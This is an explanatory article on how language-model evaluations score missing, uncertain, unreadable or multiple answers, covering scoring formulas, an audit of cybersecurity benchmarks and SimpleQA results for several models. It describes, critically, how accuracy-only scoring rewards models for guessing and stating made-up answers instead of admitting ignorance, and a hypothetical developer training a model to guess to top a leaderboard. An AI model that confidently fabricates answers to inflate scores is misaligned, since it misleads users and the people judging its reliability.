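# How Language-Model Evaluations Score Answers That Are Missing, Uncertain, Cut Off or Multiple

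## What can happen to an answer, and the ways to score it

A language model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Researchers test what a model knows or can do with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and they usually publish the result as an accuracy, such as 82%. But models do not always give one clear answer. Sometimes a model says that it does not know, declines on safety grounds, reaches its length limit before finishing, gives two possible answers, or writes something that the scoring program cannot read. Whoever runs the evaluation has to decide how to score such replies, and the decision can change the published accuracy by a few percentage points or by nearly 100.

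### From question to score

The evaluator sends the model a question, often with instructions about the form of the answer, and the model writes a reply. A grader, which may be a program, a person or a second language model, compares the reply with the answer key and labels it correct or incorrect. Software turns the labels into numbers and averages them. In an automated evaluation, as NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it, no person judges the individual replies. (NAAIMES is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.)

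Grading is cruder than one might expect. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, includes a dozen ready-made scorers, which Inspect's *Standard Scorers* introduces with the question "What is the capital of France?" and the target "Paris". The scorer in that example passes a reply only if it ends with the target, so it marks "The capital is Paris" right and "Paris is the capital of France" wrong. A looser scorer passes any reply that contains "Paris", including "Paris or Lyon". A stricter method instructs the model to finish with a line starting "ANSWER:" and grades only what follows. It marks a reply without that line incorrect, whatever else the reply contains. For long or open-ended answers, the evaluator can use a second language model as the grader, but that model can also make mistakes.

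The evaluation then averages the scores. By default, according to Inspect's *Custom Scorers*, a correct answer counts as 1, a partly correct one as 0.5, and an incorrect or missing one as 0. Two correct answers, one wrong answer and one missing answer therefore average (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4, or 50%. Two correct and two wrong answers also average 50%, so the average alone can't distinguish wrong answers from missing ones.

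### The possible outcomes

Suppose a model is asked for the boiling point of chlorine in degrees Celsius and told to end its response with a line containing "ANSWER:" and a number. The right answer is about −34.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Right answer | "ANSWER: −34" |
| Wrong answer | "ANSWER: −101" (chlorine's melting point) |
| Abstention | "I don't know the boiling point of chlorine." |
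| Refusal | "I can't help with questions about toxic gases." |
| Truncation | A long calculation that stops in mid-sentence at the length limit, before any answer line |
| Invalid response | "It boils at roughly thirty-four below zero", with no answer line for the program to read |
| Several answers | "ANSWER: −34 or −101" |
| Technical failure | The connection times out and no reply arrives |

Evaluators set the length limit in tokens, the units of text, often parts of words, in which models read and write.

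Real replies do not fit these categories so neatly. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses "abstention" for any refusal to answer, whether the model lacks the knowledge or the question is dangerous. NAAIMES uses "refusal" only when safeguards hold the answer back. The narrower usage makes scores easier to interpret, because a model that refuses the chlorine question may know the number. The survey also describes partial abstention, in which a model says that it cannot answer and then guesses anyway, and a grader has to decide how to classify that reply.

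A missing answer line can mean that the model refused, that its calculation was cut off, or that it gave a right answer in the wrong format. A program that only searches for the line cannot distinguish these cases. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark of numerical values in Norwegian law, began with a single class of "uninterpretable" answers. It later defined separate categories for the cases this class had covered: refusals, replies with no value, single values in a format that the scorer does not read, and replies with several values.

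Technical failures are also difficult to score because the model may have done nothing wrong. Inspect's *Scoring Policy* treats failures differently depending on whose output failed. If the model under test answers wrongly, ignores the format, refuses or returns nothing, the question stays in the count and scores zero. If the connection breaks or the grading model produces an unreadable verdict, Inspect drops the question. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, drops both timeouts and unreadable replies. *JMed48k* (2026), which draws on Japanese licensing examinations for the health professions, counts timeouts, unreadable replies and missing results as wrong.

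A run of four questions might produce one right answer, one wrong answer, one unreadable reply and one timeout that no retry fixes. The score would be 1/3 under Inspect's policy, 1/2 under *AusClinBench*'s and 1/4 under *JMed48k*'s. All three scores are defensible, and all three would be published as "accuracy".

### Three rules and their formulas

Let N be the number of questions, C the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones. The evaluator has classed the remaining N − C − W replies as neither.

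The commonest rule counts the whole remainder as wrong. The result is overall accuracy:

**overall accuracy = C / N**

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. There are decent reasons for the rule. *JMed48k* adopts it because a licensing examination measures whether answers are correct, and because a fixed denominator prevents a model from raising its apparent accuracy by skipping difficult items. The drawback is that the score mixes different abilities. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents used to test classification, also scores unreadable replies as errors, and acknowledges that this confuses skill at classifying with skill at following instructions.

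An evaluator can instead leave the remainder out:

**accuracy on answered questions = C / (C + W)**

*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) handles invalid outputs in this way, including blank replies, half-finished ones and replies without a single clear label, on the ground that nobody could reliably convert them into answers. Wen and colleagues list the same ratio under the name "reliable accuracy". Its weakness shows at the extreme: a model that answers one question in a hundred, and gets it right, scores 100%. As *I-CALM* (2026) points out, a model can lower the error rate among its answers simply by refusing more often. So the figure needs a companion, the share of questions that received a scorable answer:

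**coverage = (C + W) / N**

Multiply the last two and C + W cancels:

(C + W)/N × C/(C + W) = C/N

Overall accuracy is coverage times accuracy on answered questions. Any two of these numbers determine the third unless coverage is zero, but one alone usually doesn't determine the other two. A model with an overall accuracy of 45% could answer every question and get 45% right, or answer half the questions and get 90% of those right. Most people would want to use these two models differently. If a model never answers, its coverage and overall accuracy are both zero, and its accuracy on answered questions is 0/0, which is undefined. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes the same of the error rate.

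The remaining option is to make a wrong answer cost more than silence. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses L points, where L is the error penalty:

**penalised score = (C − L × W) / N**

With L = 0 this is overall accuracy again. With L = 1 it is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This is the net score, which Wen and colleagues call "effective reliability". The score can fall below zero, which means the model would have scored higher by not answering any questions.

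### When answering pays

The penalty sets a level of confidence below which a guess is a bad bet. Suppose a model has a chance p of being right on some question. If it answers, it gains 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is p − L(1 − p). If it abstains, it gets 0. Answering is the better choice when

p − L(1 − p) > 0

Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and therefore

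**p > L / (1 + L)**

The break-even point is 50% for L = 1, 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9. If a model is 60% likely to be right, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points when L = 1 and 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points when L = 3, so it should answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

When wrong answers carry no penalty, the break-even point is 0, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". This is Kalai and colleagues' main criticism of ordinary accuracy. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, so a scoring rule that favours guessing can lead them to choose models that guess.

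The same threshold applies to a whole set of replies. If *a* is the accuracy on answered questions, the penalised score is coverage × (*a* − L(1 − *a*)), which is positive only if *a* is greater than L/(1 + L). Coverage affects the size of the score but not its sign, so a model with 70% accuracy on the questions it answers has a positive score at L = 1 and a negative one at L = 3, regardless of how many it attempts.

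Some evaluators would rather pay for silence than charge for errors. Kalai and colleagues show that the two come to the same thing. Give 1 point for a right answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for an error, with t = L/(1 + L). Subtract t from each of these and divide by 1 − t, and the three values become 1, 0 and −L. For L = 3, an abstention earns 0.75, and an error works out at (0 − 0.75)/0.25 = −3. Since every reply goes through the same rescaling, the order of the models cannot change. (Readers who go back to the preprint, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, will find a penalty of 2 printed beside the 75% threshold. That is a slip; the formula there gives 3.)

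This scoring assumes that the prompt states the penalty. Many evaluators instead apply the formula afterwards to replies from a model that was not told the penalty, but the result then partly measures how well the model's usual tendency to guess or abstain happens to suit the chosen L. Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, in which each question states how it will be scored. For example, a question might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points and "I don't know" scores 0. The model can then adjust how readily it guesses to suit each test.

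### An invented example

Two imaginary models take the same 100-question test. Model A answers every question and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on the other 30.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 60 / 40 / 0 | 55 / 15 / 30 |
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 60% | 78.6% |
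| Net score (L = 1), points per 100 questions | 20 | 40 |
| Penalised score, L = 3 | −60 | 10 |
| Penalised score, L = 9 | −300 | −80 |

A has the higher overall accuracy, and B does better on every other measure except coverage. B scores higher than A if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.2 points. At L = 9, both models score lower than a program that answers "I don't know" to all 100 questions. Matching that program would require getting 90% of attempted questions right, and even B gets only 78.6%.

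Suppose B's developer wants to top a leaderboard that ranks by overall accuracy, and trains the model to guess instead of abstaining. If only 6 of the 30 guesses are right, B has 61 right answers and overtakes A, even though it may have learned no new facts. Its wrong answers rise from 15 to 39, and its net score drops from 40 to 22.

### Which figure to use

NAAIMES advises evaluators to choose metrics that fit the purpose of the evaluation. Here the choice depends on who will use the result. Someone who asks a model many questions and wants to know how often it answers correctly should look at overall accuracy, which is slightly higher for A. Accuracy on answered questions is more useful to someone who already has an answer and is deciding whether to trust it, and that person should prefer B.

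In the second comparison, B's 78.6% covers only the 70 questions it answered, which may well have been the easier ones. The figure therefore doesn't show how B would do on the rest, or whether it abstained on the right questions. *I-CALM* addresses this by adding a second stage, in which the evaluator asks the model for its best guess after each abstention. The model was right to abstain if most of these forced guesses are wrong, and too cautious if most are right.

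The penalised score is the natural choice where mistakes do damage, but the penalty L is hard to choose. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. No single penalty suits both. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends publishing scores over a range of penalties, so that developers can see the ranking at the penalty that matches how serious a failure would be for them. That seems sensible, though it gives up the single headline number favoured for leaderboards.

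With a penalty, the evaluator must also decide how to score replies that are neither answers nor honest abstentions. Suppose B's 30 missing answers had instead been replies that the scoring program could not read. If the evaluator treats them as unanswered, B's net score is 40. If they count as errors, B has 55 right answers and 45 wrong ones, for a net score of 10.

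## Unreadable answers left out of the count: Gemma-4 on a cybersecurity benchmark

When a scoring program cannot read a reply, the evaluator can leave it out or count it as wrong. For the imaginary model B, that choice moved the net score from 40 to 10. The effect is far larger for a real model, Google's Gemma-4, on one task in a cybersecurity benchmark. Its 1,000 replies give an accuracy of 100.0% if the evaluator leaves out the unreadable ones and 0.2% if the evaluator counts them as wrong.

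Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found this in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks with a total of 48,662 questions. They tested ten models on each benchmark twice. They first used the benchmark's own prompts, settings and scoring script, filling in anything its makers had left unspecified. They then used a standardised pipeline that, where the benchmarks allowed it, applied common conventions to every step from the prompt to the final percentage. They also saved the raw replies so they could rescore the same text under a different rule.

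### Two readable answers in a thousand

The task belongs to CTI-Bench, a benchmark on cyber threat intelligence. The model reads a public description of a software flaw, such as a memory bug in the Linux kernel, and has to identify the flaw's root cause in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software weakness types. The prompt asks for a last line containing only the catalogue code, such as CWE-79 for cross-site scripting. A script then searches the reply for a code of that form.

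Of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies, only two contained a code, and both codes were right. Another 945 contained text but no code, and 53 were empty. One of the sample replies that Berriche and colleagues print is the number 262594 repeated over and over. CTI-Bench's script drops unreadable replies from the denominator, so it scores Gemma-4 as two right out of two, or 100%.

| Calculation | Gemma-4's accuracy | Rank among the ten models |
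|---|---|---|
| Right answers / readable replies (released script) | 2/2 = 100.0% | 1st |
| Right answers / all questions, same replies | 2/1,000 = 0.2% | 10th |
| Right answers / all questions, new replies from the standardised pipeline | 70.9% | 5th |

Neither of the first two figures measures what Gemma-4 knows about software flaws. The 100.0% rests on two questions, and a model that is right half the time would get both right one time in four. Those two questions may also differ from the other 998. The 0.2% counts 998 replies as mistakes about software, even though a string of digits contains no judgment about software. From this tally alone, the model's accuracy could lie anywhere between the two figures, and only new replies could narrow the range.

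The standardised pipeline got them by putting each question into Gemma-4's own chat template, the formatting that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply should begin. CTI-Bench's published code was written for models hosted by their developers and had no such template for models run locally. The new pipeline also required at least 50 tokens of output from local models, to prevent empty replies, and used a second language model, GPT-5.4, to read the answers. Berriche and colleagues did not test these changes one by one on this task, so it isn't clear which of them stopped Gemma-4 from replying with strings of digits. Using GPT-5.4 to read the answers is unlikely to have been enough on its own, since the old replies contained almost no codes to read.

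The audit lists 19 combinations of model and task, all scored as plain accuracy, where the choice of denominator changes the result by more than five points. In all 19, accuracy on readable replies is closer than overall accuracy to the same model's score under the standardised pipeline, and in 12 it is within seven points of that score. For example, Primus-Nemotron, a model specialised in cybersecurity, gave readable answers to only 101 of the 1,072 questions in one task of the SECURE benchmark. It got 91.1% of those 101 right, and after the repairs it scored 91.0% on the full set.

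In the other seven combinations, accuracy on readable replies differs from the standardised score by more than 20 points, and in six of those it is lower. On another SECURE task, Gemma-4 gave 14 readable answers and got 6 of them right, or 42.9%, but it scored 92.3% under the standardised pipeline. The standardised score is only an estimate, since it depends on the new prompts and the new reader. Still, the comparison suggests that leaving out unreadable replies often gives a fair idea of a model's knowledge but occasionally produces huge errors, which can't be detected from the percentage alone.

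### Unreadable severity ratings

The denominator also matters where answers earn graded credit. AthenaBench, a related benchmark, includes a task in which the model rates the severity of a software flaw on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10. The scoring script takes the distance between each predicted rating and the official one, averages these distances to get the mean absolute deviation (MAD), and converts the result to a percentage:

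**score = 100 × max(0, 1 − MAD/7.7)**

The released script averages only the ratings it can read. Berriche and colleagues counted the unreadable ones too, giving each the maximum deviation of 10. Nine of the ten models lost points, with a median loss of 55.9. Gemma-4's score fell from 85.4% to 0.0%.

This correction is harsher than giving an unreadable reply zero credit, because it assigns a deviation of 10, and the score already reaches zero at 7.7. For example, if a model scores 85.4% on the half of its ratings that the script can read, its total would be 42.7% if the unreadable half earned nothing, but 27.8% with the maximum deviation. The median of 55.9 points therefore partly reflects the severity of the penalty.

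Gemma-4 scored 85.4% on this task with the released script and 87.8% under the standardised pipeline. With the same change, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 fell from 83.1% to 58.9%.

### Settings that silence a model

In several cases the evaluation's own settings caused the unreadable replies. RedSage-Bench uses a line break as its stop sequence, the string of characters at which the software cuts off a model's reply. This works for a model that replies with a single letter, but Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, and the reasoning contains a line break before any answer appears. Every reply reached the scoring script empty, and Qwen3.6 scored 0.0% on all five tasks. After Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, allowed enough tokens for the reasoning to finish, and stripped out the reasoning before reading the answer, the average rose to 85.9%.

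SecEval limits replies to five tokens because each answer is only a few letters long. The auditors accessed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through a Microsoft service that rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The evaluation script saved the error messages as replies, searched them for the letters A to D, and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3% based on the letters it found. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. If the script had dropped failed requests, as Inspect's policy does, there would have been no questions left to score, and someone would probably have noticed that the score was missing.

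Another benchmark, CyberMetric, ends its prompt with an instruction to reply in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stands for the chosen letter. Gemma-4 repeated the placeholder on 404 of 500 questions and scored 4.0%. Foundation-Sec, a cybersecurity model, returned nothing on 490 and scored 1.0%. Under the standardised pipeline, which has a clearer instruction, Gemma-4 scored 95.2% and Foundation-Sec scored 85.2%.

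Choosing a better denominator would not have corrected any of these low scores. When most replies are unreadable, the evaluator should first find out why. Readers of the published result usually can't tell that anything went wrong, because seven of the eight benchmarks don't document which replies they include in the denominator. Berriche and colleagues recommend reporting the rate of invalid responses along with the score.

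### Answers that the script misses or misreads

Sometimes a reply contains an answer but the script fails to find it. RedSage-Bench comes with three rules for reading replies and does not specify which is official. Primus-Merged, another cybersecurity model, often gives the right letter and then continues with more text. It scores 0.3% if the whole reply must match the answer key and 80.0% if only the beginning must match.

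A script can also extract an answer that the model never gave. On one SECURE task, Primus-Merged repeated the list of options or wrote an explanation on 950 of 1,072 questions. The script took the first option letter in the reply, which in a repeated list is always A. Primus-Merged scored 11.4%, against 78.5% under the standardised pipeline. This error is harder to spot than an empty reply because the script reports high coverage.

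These are extreme cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) reports a more ordinary one. It tested eight small models on the 5,700 questions of MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of a widely used multiple-choice test. Scripts searching for fixed patterns found no answer in 5.5% of free-form replies, 8.2% of replies with step-by-step reasoning, and 0.6% of replies to prompts that prescribed a format. Replacing the scripts with xFinder, a language model specialised in extracting answers, raised average accuracy by 1.9 points for free-form replies, 2.7 points for those with reasoning, and 0.3 points where the prompt prescribed a format.

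Requiring a fixed format makes replies easier to read, but it may also make them worse. With xFinder extracting the answers, the models averaged 60.3% when they reasoned step by step and 58.0% when they had to use a fixed format. xFinder also makes mistakes. On replies with reasoning, its agreement with human readers was 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, compared with 84.3 for the patterns and 97.0 between two human readers.

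Many benchmarks now use text patterns to extract the answer from a reply, and turn to a language model if the patterns fail. In *MEENA (PersianMMMU)* (2025), a set of Persian exam questions, the patterns find nothing in about half of cases, and a small OpenAI model then infers the choice. *LEMON* (2026), a test of how well models understand instructional videos, uses a similar fallback and marks the reply incorrect if that also fails.

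In the cybersecurity audit, GPT-5.4 read all the replies under the standardised pipeline, with instructions not to infer or improve an answer. Human annotators judged it correct on 113 of 120 deliberately difficult cases. Since GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten models being tested, Berriche and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade the replies from nine of them, including GPT-5.4. The two graders agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and GPT-5.4 gave itself a score only 0.22 points higher than Sonnet did.

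### What happened to the rankings

When the auditors switched to the standardised pipeline, nine of the ten models, all but GPT-5.4, moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose three to seven places on all eight benchmarks. On MMLU-CS, the smallest benchmark at 100 questions, all four cybersecurity models fell three to seven places, and the new ranking was closer to the reverse of the old ranking than to the old ranking.

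These shifts reflect all the pipeline changes together, including new prompts, new length limits and a new reader, and the audit does not isolate how much of the reordering came from the denominator. Only three of the eight benchmarks had the denominator problem, yet the order of the models changed on all eight. Berriche and colleagues also separated the effect of generating new replies from that of reading them differently. On five benchmarks, the new replies reordered the models more than the change of reader did. On AthenaBench, the change of reader made almost no difference to the order.

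The large shifts are unlikely to be due to chance in which questions the benchmarks included. When the auditors resampled the questions 5,000 times, every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of samples. They did not estimate how much the scores would vary if the models answered the same questions again.

### Wrong, left out or replaced by a guess

Some replies will still be unreadable after the obvious faults are fixed, so the evaluator needs a rule for scoring them. *JMed48k*, the benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts them as wrong, partly so that no model gains by skipping hard questions. This also means that every model is scored on the same set of questions. CTI-Bench leaves unreadable replies out of the count, so Gemma-4's 100.0% covers two questions and Primus-Nemotron's 71.7% covers about 127, while the other eight models' scores each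 cover more than 900 of the 1,000.

One objection to this rule is that it scores formatting, which the benchmark isn't meant to test. Berriche and colleagues found that none of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks is designed to measure whether a model follows an output format. A model that identifies the root cause of a flaw but writes it in the wrong place loses as much credit as one that fails to identify it. The objection is weaker if the output is meant to feed another program, which couldn't use an unreadable reply even if the answer in it were correct.

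How much the rule affects scores also depends on how hard the evaluator tries to read the reply. *JMed48k*'s program accepts an option's letter, its full text, a boxed or bracketed label, a circled digit and several Japanese phrases meaning "the answer is". Only a reply that fits none of these counts as unreadable. Berriche and colleagues follow the same order in their standardised pipeline. They repair the prompts, read the replies generously, and then count any that are still unreadable as wrong. That seems the best default, although they list a defensible alternative, which is to leave unreadable replies out.

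Asking again can also reduce the problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) collected five replies per question from each of two models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and kept the first well-formatted one. The researchers dropped a question only if neither model gave a readable reply in any of its five attempts. They were preparing material for a study of grading models, so it mattered little whether the remaining questions were typical. It would matter for a published accuracy figure, and an evaluator who allows retries should report how many each model needed.

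An evaluator who can't decide between the two rules can publish both results. *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung et al., 2023) reports ChatGPT's accuracy on US medical licensing exam questions both with and without "indeterminate" replies included.

On multiple-choice tests there is a third option, which is to replace an unreadable reply with a random guess. *MRAG-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for models that look up images, does this after its patterns and a fallback model have both failed. The rule puts a model that writes gibberish on a par with one that picks letters blindly. If U replies out of N are unreadable and each question has k options, the expected score is

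**C/N + U/(kN)**

where C is again the number of right answers. Applied to the audit's figures for CTI-Bench's four-option questions, the formula gives the results in the third column.

| Model | Unreadable left out | Unreadable wrong | Random guess (expected) | Standardised pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 52.9% | 12.9% | about 32% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.3 | 66.1% | 24.7% | about 40% | 65.6% |
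| Primus-Merged | 17.6% | 0.2% | about 25% | 45.0% |

Replacing unreadable replies with random guesses lifts Primus-Merged's score from almost zero to 25%, although hardly any of its replies were readable. This gain shrinks as the number of options grows. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, which cuts the chance of a lucky guess from 25% to 10% (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024, *MMLU-Pro*). If 8.2% of replies were unreadable, as with step-by-step reasoning in the study by Molfese and colleagues, random guesses would add about 0.8 points on a ten-option test and 2 points on a four-option one. The guide to MMLU-Pro's code, *MMLU Pro*, reports that the choice of extraction method has only a "minor impact on the results". With ten options and few unreadable replies, scoring those replies as random guesses instead of zeros should also make little difference.

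Replacing a missing answer with a random guess is reasonable when the model does not know the answer, but not when it knows the answer and formats it badly. *JMed48k* tested the first case by removing the images from questions that came with one. GPT-5 mini declined to answer 20.3% of these questions. When asked again and explicitly allowed to guess, it got 24.5% right, not much better than the roughly 20% expected by chance.

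Even there, the scoring rule affected the conclusion. Seeing the images improved GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 23.1 points if the researchers counted refusals as wrong, 12.2 if they left them out, and 18.1 if they assumed the refused questions would be answered correctly as often as the forced guesses were.

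## "I don't know" counted as wrong: two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

An unreadable reply usually points to a fault in the evaluation, which a better prompt or better answer extraction can often fix. "I don't know" is readable and may be the most honest reply a model can give, but ordinary accuracy scores it zero, the same as a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, this scoring ranks OpenAI's o4-mini above the newer GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

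### The questions and the three grades

SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short questions with one answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built it. One annotator wrote each question and its answer, and a second annotator answered it independently. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched. The first annotator also had to find a question that OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, answered incorrectly in at least one of four replies, so low scores are part of the design.

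A third annotator answered a sample of 1,000 questions, and disagreements with the answer key exposed problems in about 3% of the questions, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that contradict each other. The questions are also repetitive. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found 119 about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and produced a cleaned set of 1,000 questions.

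A language model grades each reply by comparing it with the reference answer. Wei and colleagues illustrate the three grades with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst.

| Grade | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The reply contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it | "Wout Weghorst" |
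| Incorrect | The reply contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively | "Virgil van Dijk" |
| Not attempted | The reply does not fully give the reference answer and does not contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

The last grade covers abstentions, replies that tell the user to look up the answer, and figures too vague to be right or wrong, such as "more than 50k" when the answer is 120,000. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, 100 from each grade, and disagreed with the grader on only two.

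### More right answers and far more wrong ones

Kalai and colleagues asked both models all 4,326 questions without saying how they would score the replies. The first three rows of the table are their results, and the other rows are calculated from those three.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right (overall accuracy) | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Not attempted | 63.2% | 2.6% |
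| Coverage | 36.8% | 97.4% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 43.5% | 21.1% |
| Net score, points per 100 questions | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| F-score (explained below) | 0.234 | 0.209 |

o4-mini got about 200 more questions right than GPT-5-mini and about 2,400 more wrong, or twelve extra errors for each extra right answer. Overall accuracy registers only the 200. A penalty of a tenth of a point per error would already put GPT-5-mini ahead.

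Other runs produced the same reversal. In a blog post accompanying their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues reported that GPT-5-mini got 22% of questions right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. Haas and colleagues at Google tested both models on their cleaned set. o4-mini was more accurate overall (23.0% to 17.3%), but GPT-5-mini was more accurate when counting only the questions each model answered (42.8% to 23.8%). GPT-5-mini left between 52% and 63% of questions unanswered across the three runs, so its exact figures are only a rough guide, but the pattern seems reliable.

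### SimpleQA's F-score

Wei and colleagues did not intend overall accuracy to stand alone. They proposed the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy on answered questions. Let A be the number of answered questions, so that A = C + W. The harmonic mean of C/N and C/A is

2 / (N/C + A/C)

which simplifies to

**F = 2C / (N + A)**

For GPT-5-mini this gives 2 × 16.0/(100 + 36.8) = 0.234, and for o4-mini 2 × 20.6/(100 + 97.4) = 0.209. GPT-5-mini scores higher, but the gap is small given how many more errors o4-mini makes. Every question adds 1 to the denominator through N, and an answered question adds another 1 through A, so a wrong answer lowers the score only slightly more than an abstention does.

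How confident should a model be before a guess pays? Suppose it replaces one abstention with a guess that has a chance p of being right. On average C rises by p, while A rises by 1 and N stays the same. The guess raises the expected F-score if

2(C + p) / (N + A + 1) > 2C / (N + A)

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves p(N + A) > C, and therefore

**p > C / (N + A) = F/2**

A guess raises the expected F-score when its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score. For GPT-5-mini that threshold is 11.7%, the same as under a penalty of only 0.13 points per error. Wei and colleagues warn only that a guess with at least an even chance of being right always helps. That is true because F cannot exceed 1, but a model with a low score also gains from guesses that are much less likely to be right. Because the threshold depends on the model's other answers, a guess with a 20%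 chance of being right helps a model whose F-score is 0.2 and hurts one whose F-score is 0.6, even though the question and the risk of misleading someone are the same.

Wei and colleagues recognised the loophole and suggested closing it with a fixed penalty for wrong answers. A one-point penalty would have reversed their ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o had the higher F-score, 38.4% to 35.0%, but subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones gives −22.6 for GPT-4o and −7.2 for Claude, which left 35% of the questions unanswered. With a nine-point penalty, none of the eight models they tested would have scored above zero.

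### Why abstaining never pays under right-or-wrong grading

With overall accuracy the break-even point is zero. Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this, which holds for any test that meets a few conditions:

- The list of possible replies to a question is finite, and the model knows which of them are abstentions.
- The grader gives each reply either 0 or 1. Every abstention gets 0, and at least one other reply gets 1.
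- The model may be unsure which replies would get 1, but it can assign probabilities to the possibilities, and it wants the highest expected score.

Whatever the truth is, some reply other than an abstention earns the point, so these replies' probabilities of being right must sum to at least 1. There are finitely many such replies, so at least one has a probability greater than zero. Its expected score equals that probability, while an abstention's expected score is zero, so the best reply is never an abstention.

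A birthday has 365 possible dates, ignoring leap years, so the best guess has at least a 1 in 365 chance of being correct. The proof shows that guessing raises the expected score, but the gain may be trivial, as in this example, and a model that is also meant to avoid misleading people has a good reason to forgo it.

Some tests don't meet the second condition. In one question from BBQ, a benchmark on social bias, a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of a bombing, and the model must say who likely planted the bomb. The answer key lists "I don't know" as correct, so an abstention earns the point.

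Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks from four leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for an abstention. Besides MMLU-Pro, these included GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (repairing real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user in any meaningful way and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so a made-up answer could outscore "I don't know".

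Kalai and colleagues surveyed a small sample of ten evaluations, chosen for their influence from leaderboards as they stood in June 2025. One of those leaderboards draws on a collection of hundreds of evaluations, some of which give credit for abstaining. AA-Omniscience, another test of factual recall, deducts points for errors. The survey still supports the claim that the prominent benchmarks of 2025 mostly gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the argument depends only on that claim.

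### Telling the two models to guess

Low accuracy could mean that GPT-5-mini knows less than o4-mini or only that it guesses less. To distinguish these explanations, Kalai and colleagues asked the same questions with an open rubric, adding an instruction never to abstain.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Wrong | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| Not attempted | 1.5% | 0.4% |

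One added line raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 5.8 points, putting it ahead of o4-mini, which had led by 4.6 points. The difference between the models is statistically significant both before and after the change (p < 0.01). In the original comparison, o4-mini was guessing and GPT-5-mini mostly wasn't.

GPT-5-mini had evidently been declining questions it was unlikely to get right. When instructed to guess, it answered 61.7 more questions per hundred but got only 5.8 more right. If the answers it gave without that instruction stayed about the same, 9.4% of its extra guesses were right, compared with 43.5% of its original answers. Because 9.4% is below the break-even point of 11.7%, the extra guesses should have lowered its F-score, and it did fall, from 0.234 to 0.220.

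### A check that makes larger models abstain

Developers can reduce errors by making a model abstain when it seems unsure, but whether they do may depend on how it affects their published scores. To study this, Kalai and colleagues tested four larger models on SimpleQA in February 2026: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

The method was a consistency check. The model answered the question twice, independently, and the same model then judged whether the two answers agreed. The system returned the first answer if they did and "I don't know" otherwise. This should work because, when Wei and colleagues put the same question to a model 100 times, the answers that came up more often were more likely to be right.

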